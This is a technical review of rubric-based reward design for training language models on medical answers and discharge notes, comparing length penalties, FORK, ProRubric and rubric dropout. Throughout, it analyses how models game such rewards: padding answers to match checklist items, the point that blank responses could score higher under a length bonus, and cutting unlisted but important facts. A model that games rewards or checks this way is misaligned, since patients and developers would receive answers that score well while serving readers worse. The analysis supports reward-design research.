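Cruz and Rey-Blanco's MDIA is a chain of specialised steps built on Google's Gemini models. Its developers tuned it on HealthBench Professional, where an earlier version wrote 4,383 characters on average. They then told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and added the rule "Cut verbosity, never content". The system could delete filler and preambles but had to keep content such as doses, time windows and warning signs. The average answer shrank to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

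The new answers were 1,594 characters shorter. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the smaller length penalty alone should have raised the adjusted score by 4.7 points, but it rose by only 1.1, so the raw score probably fell by about 3.6. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored the shorter version lower (65.9, down from 67.7), according to the paper's main results, though a footnote reverses the two figures. Each score has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the changes are uncertain. Still, it looks as if the system cut some content that earned rubric points, despite the rule against doing so.

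Cruz and Rey-Blanco had already seen signs of this danger. Among the system's own answers, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47 out of 1, which the researchers attribute to missing clinical facts. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. But the short and long answers were to different questions, so the shortest may have been to the questions the system knew least about.

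The target length was chosen using the same 525 cases that were used for the final reported score. The target therefore suits this benchmark and penalty, but we can't assume it suits doctors.

### What a charge per character misses

A length adjustment removes some bloat. Under the plain coverage reward, Note B's "Transfuse if haemoglobin falls below 7" added about 0.08 points out of 100 to the expected score. The sentence has 39 characters, counting the full stop, so an adjustment at the HealthBench rate subtracts 0.23 points. Training on the adjusted score would therefore favour leaving it out.

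The results for whole notes are less encouraging.

| Note | Coverage | Adjusted at 2.99 | Adjusted at 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.8 | 87.9 | 84.3 |
| B | 100.0 | 88.0 | 94.1 |
| C | 80.8 | 86.7 | 83.7 |

Notes A and B nearly tie at the higher rate, and Note B scores much higher at the lower one. OpenAI chose these rates for other rubrics, and a steeper rate would put Note A first. But Notes A and C differ by only 200 characters, so the adjustment separates a safe note from a dangerous one by about a point. TREC's formula separated them by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, because minor facts couldn't make up for missing vital ones.

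The adjustment subtracts the same amount for every character, regardless of content. This does little harm when the checklist is good. The sentence "Take the blood thinner for three months, then stop" loses about 0.3 points for its length and earns 19, so cutting it would lower the score.

If the checklist omits the lung nodule, mentioning it doesn't change the score under a plain coverage reward, and a model might include it anyway. With the length adjustment, a 100-character sentence about the nodule lowers the score by 0.6 points. The adjustment makes an incomplete checklist more dangerous, because it penalises the model for including any important fact the checklist leaves out.

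A length penalty can also lead models to leave out facts that are on the list but carry too little weight. In the editing experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, deleting an answer's key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points. If the true loss is about that size, deleting a key recommendation longer than 150 characters would raise the score at HealthBench's penalty rate.

The rate is also the same for simple and complicated patients, so the hundredth sentence about a patient who spent two months in intensive care lowers the score as much as the hundredth sentence about a sore throat. TREC's allowance handled this better because it allowed more length for answers with more listed facts to report. The 2,000-character reference length matters little in training, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and the constant cancels out.

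Models can also save characters in ways that don't help the reader. A British doctor might shorten the blood thinner instruction to "DOAC 3/12", meaning a particular class of blood thinner for three months. That saves about 40 characters and earns a quarter of a point, but a reader could take "3/12" for a date. A language model grading the note would probably recognise the abbreviation and give full credit, even though the patient might not understand it.

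Models can also exploit the bonus for short answers. By the published formula, a blank response would gain 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard. Three of the six models that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained had scored zero on HealthBench Hard before that training, so they would have scored higher with blank responses. OpenAI doesn't tell its models about the length penalty in their prompts, which prevents them from adapting to it during the test. But a model could still learn to exploit it if a developer used the adjusted score as a training reward.

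### Shorter answers with higher scores

OpenAI's results on HealthBench Professional show that developers don't always have to choose between short answers and complete ones.

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 590 fewer characters than GPT-5.5's and scored 6.9 raw points higher. The smaller length penalty added only 1.7 points, so most of the improvement did not come from the adjustment. Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the same family, also wrote less than GPT-5.5 and had higher raw scores. OpenAI's corrected figures for Astra show the same trend.

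The system cards don't explain how OpenAI achieved this. It may have trained the models to be concise, or a more capable model may be better at working out what a clinician is asking for. Either way, GPT-5.5's extra length wasn't necessary for a good score, even on a benchmark that tends to reward length.

Results were less favourable on HealthBench, the older benchmark. Sol's answers were 549 characters shorter than GPT-5.5's, and its raw score was 2.8 points lower. Adjusting for length shifted the comparison by 3.3 points in Sol's favour, putting it just ahead. Astra then scored 1.3 raw points higher than Sol at almost exactly the same length, recovering about half of the 2.8-point drop.

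## Adding a charge for unnecessary content to the reward

Ryu and colleagues propose FORK, a reward that is more selective than a length adjustment because it penalizes only the sentences that are unnecessary or false. A model trained with FORK wrote answers well under half as long as those of a model trained on a plain coverage reward. A judge preferred most of the FORK-trained model's answers to the base model's, but it preferred the base model's answers to nearly all of the coverage-trained model's.

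### How FORK scores a response

FORK uses the same rubric as a coverage reward and computes coverage, here called recall, in the usual way, but it also measures precision.

The grader first divides the response into n units of about a sentence each. It discards greetings, headings and transitions but otherwise leaves the wording almost unchanged.

It then takes each criterion that the response meets and lists the sentences that supply what the criterion asks for. Let mⱼᵢ be 1 if sentence i helps to meet criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and let Kⱼ be the number of sentences that help to meet criterion j. Each criterion has one credit, which those sentences share equally, so sentence i receives

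aⱼᵢ = mⱼᵢ / Kⱼ

from criterion j. Its total credit is the sum over all the criteria:

cᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ.

Only one sentence in Note B mentions the flu vaccination, so it gets a whole credit. Three sentences mention the blood thinner, so each gets a third of a credit. "Transfuse if haemoglobin falls below 7" matches nothing on the checklist, so it gets no credit.

Next, the grader reads the response with each sentence's credit beside it, but without the rubric, and chooses a threshold τ. A sentence is necessary if its credit reaches the threshold:

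Nᵢ = 1 if cᵢ ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold can differ between responses. It should be low when the question calls for a list, because several sentences may properly share the credit for one criterion. It should be higher when a few points would answer the question, because many sentences that each earn little credit then suggest padding.

This formula treats the first mention of the blood thinner and the two repeats the same, since all three have the same credit. The grader's instructions therefore add a step that isn't in the formulas, which is to go through the sentences above the threshold and remove any that duplicates an earlier one. With a threshold of 0.25, the grader would keep Note B's first mention of the blood thinner and reject the two repeats.

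Separately, the grader checks the facts. Cᵢ is 1 if everything that sentence i asserts is correct, and 0 if any of it is wrong. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both tests:

P = (N₁C₁ + N₂C₂ + … + NₙCₙ) / n.

Finally, FORK combines precision with recall, R, in an F-score:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

TREC used the same formula with β = 5. Ryu and colleagues mainly used β = 1, which weights precision and recall equally and reduces the formula to 2PR / (P + R), and β = 1.25, which gives slightly more weight to recall.

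A simple average of precision and recall would be easier to explain but also easier to exploit. A discharge summary that consists of one correct sentence about the blood thinner has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/26, or 0.19. The average is 0.60, while the F-score is only 0.32. When Ryu and colleagues trained a model on the average instead of the F-score, recall was 6.3 percentage points lower and precision was only 2.1 points higher.

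### The three notes under FORK

Suppose the grader accepts 7 of the 8 sentences in Note A as necessary and correct, 12 of the 40 in Note B, and 9 of the 10 in Note C.

| Note | Precision | Recall | F-score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Note B falls from first place to a distant last. But Note C, which omits the blood thinner, now scores slightly higher than Note A. The two notes have the same recall, so the difference comes from precision, which doesn't use the checklist's weights. A sentence about the flu vaccination counts as much as one about the blood thinner. "The fever settled on the third day" also counts as necessary because it is on the checklist. Changing β doesn't help, because Note C has higher precision and equal recall.

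The credits also ignore the weights, so a sentence about an important fact can earn less than one about a minor fact. Note A has two sentences about what the blood thinner is for and when to stop it, and each gets half a credit. A minor fact that fits into one sentence gets a whole credit. If the grader set the threshold at 0.6, it would reject both sentences about the blood thinner.

FORK does change the value of adding a sentence, however. Under a plain coverage reward, any sentence with some chance of matching a criterion was worth adding. Under FORK, adding a sentence that matches nothing lowers Note A's F-score from 0.84 to 0.79, while adding the flu vaccination raises it to 0.87. A sentence that might match a one-point item is therefore worth adding to Note A only if its chance of matching is above about 64%.

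A five-point item can be worth including even if the chance that it's on the checklist is much lower. Adding the blood thinner to Note C would raise its score from 0.85 to 0.95, while adding a sentence that matched nothing would lower it to 0.81. A model unsure whether the blood thinner was on the checklist should therefore include it if the chance was above 28%. This resembles the earlier rule that a fact belongs in a document if p × h > c, with the item's weight in place of the harm from omitting it. FORK would encourage a model that writes notes like C to mention the blood thinner, but it doesn't rank Note C below a note that already does.

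### What happened in training

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that Mahmoud and colleagues used, on the medical part of RubricHub. They also tested several simpler remedies, including OnlineRubrics, which adds new criteria to the rubric during training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues introduced that method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). GPT-5.4 did the evaluation. For the win rates below, it compared the trained models with the base model without seeing the rubric.

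| Training reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) | Length (characters) | HealthBench win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 | – |
| Plain coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 | 7.1 |
| General criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 | 18.5 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 | 6.3 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 8,736 | 22.1 |
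| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 | 71.6 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 | 74.1 |

Plain coverage training raised recall by 13.1 points, and FORK raised it by 9.9. With β at 1.25, FORK had the same recall as plain coverage, 35.8%, and its responses were still less than half as long.

The paper's abstract reports that the win rate rose from 10.6% to 68.0%, and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. The lower figures are for OnlineRubrics, although the abstract presents them as results for the original coverage reward. The original coverage reward did even worse, at 3.1% and 7.1%.

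GPT-5.4 also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Plain coverage training lowered conciseness from the base model's 5.58 to 1.14, while training with FORK lowered it to 4.49. The FORK model's answers were about 45% longer than the base model's, but they scored higher for completeness (5.73 against 4.83) and safety (6.06 against 5.46). Their factual correctness was about the same as the base model's (4.81 against 4.90), while plain coverage training lowered it to 3.77.

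In one published example of the padding, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a cough medicine for it. The model trained on plain coverage gives a reasonable answer, ends with "Stay well!" and then answers the question again under headings such as "Detailed Information". It suggests cetirizine, a common allergy drug, four times. The FORK model's answer mentions the drug once, but it is still long, covering dehumidifiers and allergy testing.

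In a mathematics example, padding introduced a contradiction. The plain coverage model correctly calculated the work that a force does on a particle moving round a circle. It then added a verification step that wrongly described the force as conservative, which would make the answer zero. The model wrote that the two results conflicted, explained the conflict away and repeated its original answer.

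The gains in science were smaller, partly because plain coverage had done less damage there. On RubricHub's science prompts, the win rate was 38.6% with plain coverage and 61.5% with FORK (β = 1.25). Average length fell from 4,453 characters to 3,038, and recall fell from 31.4% to 30.4%.

On ResearchQA, a set of research questions from 75 fields, the win rate rose from 16.1% to 67.1%, but recall fell from 64.4% to 58.9%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes breadth as the benchmark's goal, so FORK may have discouraged some material worth including.

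### Why one more criterion isn't enough

A simpler alternative is to tell the grader to penalize padding. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* after noticing that models trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. They added to every checklist a requirement that the answer contain no "excessive or off-topic information", and gave it the maximum importance of 100.

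Ryu and colleagues tested a version with two general criteria. One required the response to be factually correct, and the other required every part to be needed, "with nothing repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough". Even with this explicit requirement, responses were only 8% shorter than with plain coverage, and the win rate was 4.3%.

One reason is that a general criterion is weighed against presence-based criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues found make up most of the weight in RubricHub.

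GRPO makes the problem worse. If a model writes sixteen responses to a prompt and all of them contain some padding, they all fail the criterion and lose the same number of points. The penalty then cancels out when GRPO compares each response with the group's average. A response with two unnecessary sentences has no advantage over one with twenty, while a response that includes one more listed fact still comes out ahead. FORK still distinguishes the two padded responses. If each also has ten useful sentences, their precision is 0.83 and 0.33.

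Increasing the weight of absence-based criteria fails for similar reasons. Ryu and colleagues let the grader raise these weights several-fold, but the responses were still almost as long as with plain coverage. If all the responses in a group break a criterion, or all respect it, raising its weight doesn't help to separate them. Many absence-based criteria also forbid particular falsehoods, so a bloated response can still satisfy them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained model scored 25.3 on physicians' criteria with reweighting and 26.0 without it.

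OnlineRubrics is meant to catch padding as it appears. At each training step, a language model compares responses from the current model with responses from an earlier version and turns the differences into about eight new criteria. Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives points for saying that limewater turns milky, but an answer that adds an unrequested fact about how the resulting solid dissolves in acid also gets full marks.

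In Ryu and colleagues' comparison, OnlineRubrics achieved the highest recall of any method, but its responses averaged 8,736 characters. OnlineRubrics adds its new criteria to the same sum as the old ones. Common themes among the new criteria, such as practicality and transparency, tend to be things a model can add to a response, so the longer and better list still rewards including more content.

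A more promising alternative is to drop the sum and ask the grader which of two responses is better overall. Ryu and colleagues compared each response with one from the base model and gave a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The grader's instructions included rubric coverage, correctness and necessity. The trained model won 65.4% of comparisons, nearly as many as with FORK, but recall reached only 27.5%.

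This method had an advantage in the evaluation because it trained the model to beat the base model, and the win rate measures how often it does so. When the researchers changed the judge's instructions, the method's win rate on HealthBench was 89.4%, slightly above FORK's 88.6%. Because their win rates are similar, the main reason to prefer FORK is that it covers more of the rubric.

Making responses shorter doesn't solve the problem on its own either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved the maximum length during training, which made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one of the 28 points the model had lost on physicians' criteria. A lower limit makes a model stop sooner without changing which sentences earn points. FORK changes the points that sentences earn, and the length changes as a result.

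### Hiding part of the checklist

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead remove a random part of the rubric at each training step, usually 30% to 50%, and score every response to a prompt on the criteria that remain. A generic trick, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns points on only some steps.

The experiments involved training models of three sizes and using a stronger grader to assess them on unfamiliar prompts. Late in training, dropout raised the average score by up to 3 points on HealthBench Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. Dropout adds almost no computation, since it requires no extra calls to the grader.

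But dropout doesn't penalize padding, and the remaining criteria still reward additions. The benefit was mostly a slower decline. With the largest model, the ResearchQA score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were missing, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer could combine dropout with a penalty for unnecessary content, but dropout can't replace the penalty.

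### Claim-level rewards for clinical notes

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) had already used precision and recall as a reward for clinical notes. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes. GPT-4o first listed the facts in each conversation, then split each draft note into single claims during training. Recall was the share of the conversation's facts that the note contained, and precision was the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported. The reward was ten times the F-score of the two.

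Precision rose from 84% to 90% and recall from 65% to 69% on conversations not used in training. A second collection of conversations gave similar results. When GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training, it more often rated the trained model's notes as more complete and more concise, and it found fewer invented statements in them.

However, this kind of precision measures whether a note is faithful to the conversation, not whether it is relevant. If the note for the patient who talked about a grandson's football team mentions the football, that claim counts towards precision because the patient said it. If GPT-4o listed the football among the conversation's facts, the claim also raises recall. A note that restated everything in the conversation would get full marks. The instructions told the model to include only correct and relevant information, but no part of the score depended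 on relevance.

The evaluation method that Jhaveri and colleagues adapted, *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), does try to measure selection. It compares a model's claims with a note written by a person, assuming that the person included only what was important. Including the football in the model's note would then lower precision, even though the patient mentioned it. *DocLens* separately checks whether the conversation supports each statement.

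Jhaveri and colleagues replaced the human note with the conversation itself. This helps because expert notes are scarce. But without the human note, the grader has no basis for judging what to leave out, so the method rewards coverage and penalizes only invented content.

GPT-5 may have rated the trained model's notes as briefer because removing invented statements shortened them. The training was also light, with about 800 conversations and three drafts of each note at a time. A recall of 69% suggests that the notes were still far from repeating everything, so the incentive to do so may not have had time to take effect.

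FORK avoids this gap because a true sentence must also earn credit under the rubric. It would count the football as unnecessary unless the rubric included it.

### How strong the evidence is

Ryu and colleagues' experiment supports the behaviour premise better than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlational evidence does. Ryu and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the model, prompts, rubrics, grader and training method the same, and responses shrank from 9,195 characters to 3,533. The coverage reward was therefore very probably causing the padding, because padding caused by reinforcement learning or the medical prompts alone should have remained.

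It is less clear which part of FORK helped, because its reward penalizes both errors and unnecessary content, and no version penalizes only one of them. Penalizing unsupported claims can also shorten responses, so the check on facts may explain part of the improvement.

The system of shared credits may matter less than it seems. Ryu and colleagues also tested a simpler version, which asked the grader directly whether each sentence was necessary and correct and used the answers to compute the same F-score. This version won 44.0% of comparisons, well above plain coverage but well below the full method's 68.0%. When they gave the judge different instructions, however, the two versions won 84.6% and 84.8%. The evidence that a charge per sentence works is much stronger than the evidence for using shared credits to set it.

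The improvement is also large partly because the starting point was unusually poor. The same model's responses averaged only 5,778 characters after Mahmoud and colleagues' coverage training on the same prompts. A developer whose model pads less has less to gain. FORK's win rate of 68.0% against the base model is a fairer measure than the improvement from 3.1%. Even that figure comes from a single small model, and the answers were compared by a language model, not by doctors.

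Another weakness is that graders aren't very good at judging what is necessary. The training grader's direct judgements of necessity correlated at only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. None of the five graders the team considered did better than 0.58 for necessity.

This is why Ryu and colleagues designed the shared credits. Choosing a threshold was easier for the grader, with a correlation of 0.76, but they report no correlation for matching sentences to criteria.

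The researchers tested the credits by deleting sentences from 40 of the base model's responses, starting with those the method had marked as unnecessary. They could delete about 40% of the sentences with almost no loss of recall. The method had marked 51%, so most of its marks were correct.

But recall in this test means coverage of the same rubric that produced the credits. The test shows that FORK can find sentences the rubric doesn't reward, but not whether a reader would miss them. If the author of the pneumonia checklist forgot the lung nodule, a sentence about it would earn no credit, and a note like A would lose about 5 points for including it, compared with 0.6 points under the length adjustment. FORK therefore penalises a model more heavily than the length adjustment does for including something important that the checklist's author overlooked.

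The reward in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests a partial remedy. It gives half credit for a detail that is true but missing from the reference caption. It also limits how much such details can add to recall, because without the limit the model padded its captions with correct but redundant details. With half credit, Note A would lose about 2 points for the unlisted nodule instead of 5. But "Transfuse if haemoglobin falls below 7" was also a true instruction on the ward, so its penalty would shrink in the same way.

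FORK's rule against duplicates has a similar problem. The grader's instructions say that moving a point under another heading doesn't make it new, so FORK would penalize mentioning the patient's swollen lips again under allergies, where the repetition is useful.

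## Rewarding what the reader needs in order to act

Mentioning the patient's swollen lips again under allergies adds no new fact to the discharge summary, but it is relevant because it could change what a doctor prescribes. We can judge any sentence the same way, by how much better the reader would act after reading it.

### The value of a sentence

In the 1990s, Horvitz and Barry worked out a version of this test for NASA's Mission Control (*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, 2013). Engineers there faced screens crowded with readings from the Space Shuttle's engines and sometimes had to decide quickly whether to shut an engine down.

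Let a₀ be the action the reader would choose without a certain fact, and a₁ the action the reader would choose with it. U(a) is how well action a should turn out, judged by everything in the record, including what the reader hasn't seen. The value of showing the fact is

V = U(a₁) − U(a₀).

V is zero if the reader would do the same thing with or without the fact, even if the fact is true. V can also be negative. For example, "Transfuse if haemoglobin falls below 7" might lead the family doctor to investigate bleeding that never happened.

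A writer rarely knows what the reader would otherwise do, so we can adapt the earlier rule for including a fact, p × h > c. Let p now be the chance that the fact changes the reader's action, and replace h with L, the average loss that the change avoids. Splitting the cost c into two parts gives

p × L > t + d,

where t is the cost of the reader's time and d is the cost of distraction. Distraction is the chance that this sentence makes the reader miss another fact, times the loss from missing it.

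Distraction matters even to a writer who doesn't care about the reader's time. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning adviser who wants the reader to decide well but doesn't have to spend time or effort reading. The adviser should reveal everything if there is only one issue, but with several it can be better to hold some information back so that the reader attends to the rest. This is a theorem about an idealised reader, not a measurement of doctors.

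This example compares the lung nodule with a normal blood count from the pneumonia patient's last day in hospital, with losses measured in days of healthy life. The numbers are illustrative, although the one-in-ten chance that the nodule is cancer is close to the 9.9% in the nodule study described earlier.

Suppose a patient with cancer loses two years if the diagnosis is late. A patient who misses the scan then loses 73 days on average, or 72 after subtracting a day for the burden of the scan. Suppose also that the sentence has a 50% chance of leading to a scan nobody would otherwise have arranged, and that the blood count has a 1% chance of sparing the patient a repeat test, which would take half a day.

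Each sentence takes five seconds to read. If an hour of the doctor's time is worth ten days of healthy life to other patients, they lose 0.014 days for every sentence the doctor reads. If each extra sentence also has a one in 10,000 chance of making the doctor miss a fact worth 100 days, the expected loss from distraction is another 0.010 days.

| | Lung nodule | Normal blood count |
|---|---|---|
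| Chance of changing the action (p) | 50% | 1% |
| Loss avoided (L) | 72 days | 0.5 days |
| Value (p × L) | 36 days | 0.005 days |
| Time and distraction (t + d) | 0.024 days | 0.024 days |
| Include it? | Yes | No |

The value of including the nodule is about 1,500 times the loss from the time spent reading it, so it belongs in the summary even if several of these guesses are badly wrong. It is less clear whether the blood count does. If the family doctor had been investigating anaemia before the patient fell ill, p might be 50%, and the value would rise to 0.25 days, ten times the loss.

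Facts can also be more useful together than separately. If the pending culture grows bacteria that resist one antibiotic, the doctor needs to know which antibiotic the patient took. Horvitz and Barry note that finding the best display generally requires searching every combination of facts. The ten facts on the pneumonia checklist have 1,024 combinations. They suggest shortcuts, such as valuing one fact at a time and highlighting the most valuable.

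### Facts that must all be there

A rubric's weights could follow p × L perfectly and still produce the wrong ranking, because an ordinary rubric adds them up. That is how minor facts make up for the missing blood thinner in Note C. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a real set of rubrics with the same problem, which AI researchers wrote for 65 research questions. Core findings have a weight of 3, supporting points 2 and nice-to-have details 1. Only 14% of the criteria are core findings, so they have about 23% of the total weight, and a response that missed all of them could still score 77%.

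*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric. Before training begins, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its combined weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. If group k has weight Wₖ, and sₖ is 1 when all its criteria hold and 0 otherwise, the reward is

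R = Σₖ Wₖsₖ / Σₖ Wₖ.

Suppose the four critical items on the pneumonia checklist form one group and the six minor facts form another. Note A earns 20 of the 26 points (0.77) and Note C earns 6 (0.23), although the two tied under the coverage reward. Note B still gets full marks.

ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the response contains. In the editing experiment described earlier, adding a needless, high-risk test barely changed the coverage reward but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points. Naming an item without discussing it earned 2.2 points instead of 7.3.

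The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with each reward, three times per reward.

| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up separately | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
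| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| One overall mark for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that ordinary rubric training had lost on the physicians' criteria, and it also had higher coverage. On a model twice the size, it scored 45.8 against 29.5. Most of the improvement came from the grouping, and the failure clauses added about two points.

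But a strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. In medicine, asking the grader for one overall mark worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from not giving each item separate credit. In science, however, ProRubric did clearly better than an overall mark. With a single group, every response to a prompt got the same reward about two thirds of the time, which left GRPO nothing to compare.

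ProRubric's answers were still three times as long as the base model's. The paper attributes this to the groups' scores still being added together, so more material can earn more. In one of its examples, a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, recognising the emergency is worth 59 points out of 233, so an answer that failed to send the user for urgent care could still earn 75% of the reward. Most of the failure clauses in this example also encourage longer answers by punishing omissions, such as not mentioning a CT scan, and one fails any answer that doesn't end by summarising the key safety message.

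The most promising result came from combining ProRubric with a mild penalty for drifting from the base model. The trained model scored 48.0 on the physicians' criteria and 30.5 on coverage, with answers of 4,900 characters. With the same penalty, the model trained with separate criteria scored 27.9, with answers of 12,300 characters. A stronger penalty brought both models close to the base model, mostly by preventing them from learning.

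A language model did all this scoring. It agreed with physicians about whether answers met the criteria nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but the physicians' own agreement was modest. When two judges compared medical answers without a rubric, one preferred ProRubric's model to the base model and the other preferred the base model. None of the rewards in the table beat training a model to imitate good example answers, which scored 66.3, although that model did worse than the base model on medical exam questions.

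### Counting experts, limiting length and rewarding order

After grouping the facts, someone still has to decide which are critical. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) weights each fact by how many people include it when they summarise the same source. In the paper's example, all six summaries of an industrial espionage case reported that an executive left General Motors for Volkswagen, but only three gave the date. The weights form a pyramid because few facts appear in every summary and many appear in only one.

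A summary's score is its total weight divided by the highest total possible with the same number of facts. Suppose five doctors summarise the pneumonia patient's chart, all five include the four critical items, and each minor fact appears in only one summary. Note A's five facts are worth 21 points, the maximum for five facts, so it scores 1.00. Note C's nine facts are also worth 21, but the best nine would be worth 25, so it scores 0.84. Note B also scores 1.00, because it contains every fact in this small pyramid and any facts beyond those don't lower its score.

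One expert's summary isn't enough to score a document reliably. When Nenkova and colleagues scored a news summary against a single human summary, its score ranged from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, depending on who wrote the human summary. When they used four or five human summaries, clearly worse summaries no longer outscored clearly better ones.

The number of summaries that mention a fact is also an imperfect guide to its importance. Judging by Chatterton and colleagues' interviews, hospital doctors often leave out end dates for blood thinners and reasons for stopping a drug, so a pyramid built from their summaries would give these facts little weight. It would be better to ask family doctors who had read the chart which facts matter.

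Under a fixed length limit, each sentence leaves less room for the others, but the limit has to be tight to keep out unnecessary material. The shorter limit that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested was still 4,096 tokens, and the answers averaged 6,800 characters, so the model had room for plenty of unnecessary material.

To credit order, a reward would multiply each item's weight by a factor that shrinks the later the item appears. If the factor fell by 2% per sentence, mentioning the blood thinner in sentence 23 of Note B would earn 3.2 points instead of 5. No experiments seem to have tested such a reward on clinical documents, but it is needed. In one answer from a model trained on separate criteria, the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters.

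### Testing a document on a reader

A developer can also give the document to a reader and score what the reader does with it. This estimates the value of information by experiment, because a sentence raises the score only if it helps the reader.

*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz et al., 2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to read scientific papers in pieces while keeping a running summary of at most 500 tokens. An untrained copy of the model then answered five multiple-choice questions using only the final summary. It gained a point for each right answer, lost a third of a point for each wrong one, and got nothing for responding that the summary didn't contain enough information. With four options, random guessing earns zero on average, so it doesn't inflate a summary's expected score.

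Summaries from the untrained writer scored 31.3%. Training on the reader's score raised this to 54.4%. The full method reached 66.4% by adding rewards at each step for making the right answers more likely and for staying close to the text. The untrained writer needed a budget of 2,000 tokens to score 64.3%. One version trained without the reader's score wrote summaries with more supported claims than the full method's (63.4 against 54.0), but they were less useful, scoring only 50.3%.

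Jeong and colleagues warn that a writer rewarded only for the reader's answers might invent plausible text that happens to help. This rarely happened with scientific papers, where under 1% of claims contradicted the source. In a second experiment, on conversations, the writer tracked what a user wanted and was rewarded for how accurate its notes were at the end. An assistant using those notes satisfied simulated users slightly less than one without notes (by 0.30 on a ten-point scale). With the full method, the notes helped very slightly.

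The choice of task matters too. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of hospital admission notes by training models to diagnose heart failure from them. The notes averaged 412 words and the shortest summaries 87. With the shortest summaries in place of the full notes, the chance that a model ranked a patient with heart failure above one without it fell only from 94% to 90%. Yet clinicians preferred longer summaries to the shortest ones in 9 of 12 comparisons, perhaps because the clinicians had more than one diagnosis in mind. A summary could do very well on this test while leaving out findings unrelated to heart failure, such as a lung nodule.

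A test of a discharge summary should require its reader to choose actions, such as what to prescribe when the patient asks for something for a sore knee. Ibuprofen could cause a bleed, while a phone call to the hospital takes a few minutes, so the score should depend on the harm each choice risks as well as whether it is correct.

### A reward for the discharge note

We can combine several of these ideas into a sample reward. It begins with a statement that both the writer and the grader see: "The reader is the patient's family doctor, who hasn't seen the hospital chart and has two minutes to read. The doctor must decide what to prescribe, which tests to order and which results to follow up over the next three months."

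Let k be the number of critical items, g the number that the note states correctly, and n its length in sentences. P is precision, the share of sentences that are correct and that this reader needs for this task. The length budget is M = 5 + 2.5k sentences, which gives 15 for the pneumonia patient and 40 for somebody with 14 critical items. F is 1 for a note within the budget and M/n for a longer one. The reward is

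R = g / 2k if any critical item is missing, and

R = 1/2 + PF / 2 if none is.

The four critical items act as a gate: a note scores 0.5 or higher if and only if it includes all of them. Partial credit below 0.5 lets GRPO distinguish a note with three critical items from one with none. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), a physics benchmark, uses a similar gate, limiting the level an answer can reach if it doesn't meet an indispensable requirement.

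The table uses the same precision figures as the FORK example.

| Note | Critical items | Precision (P) | Budget factor (F) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

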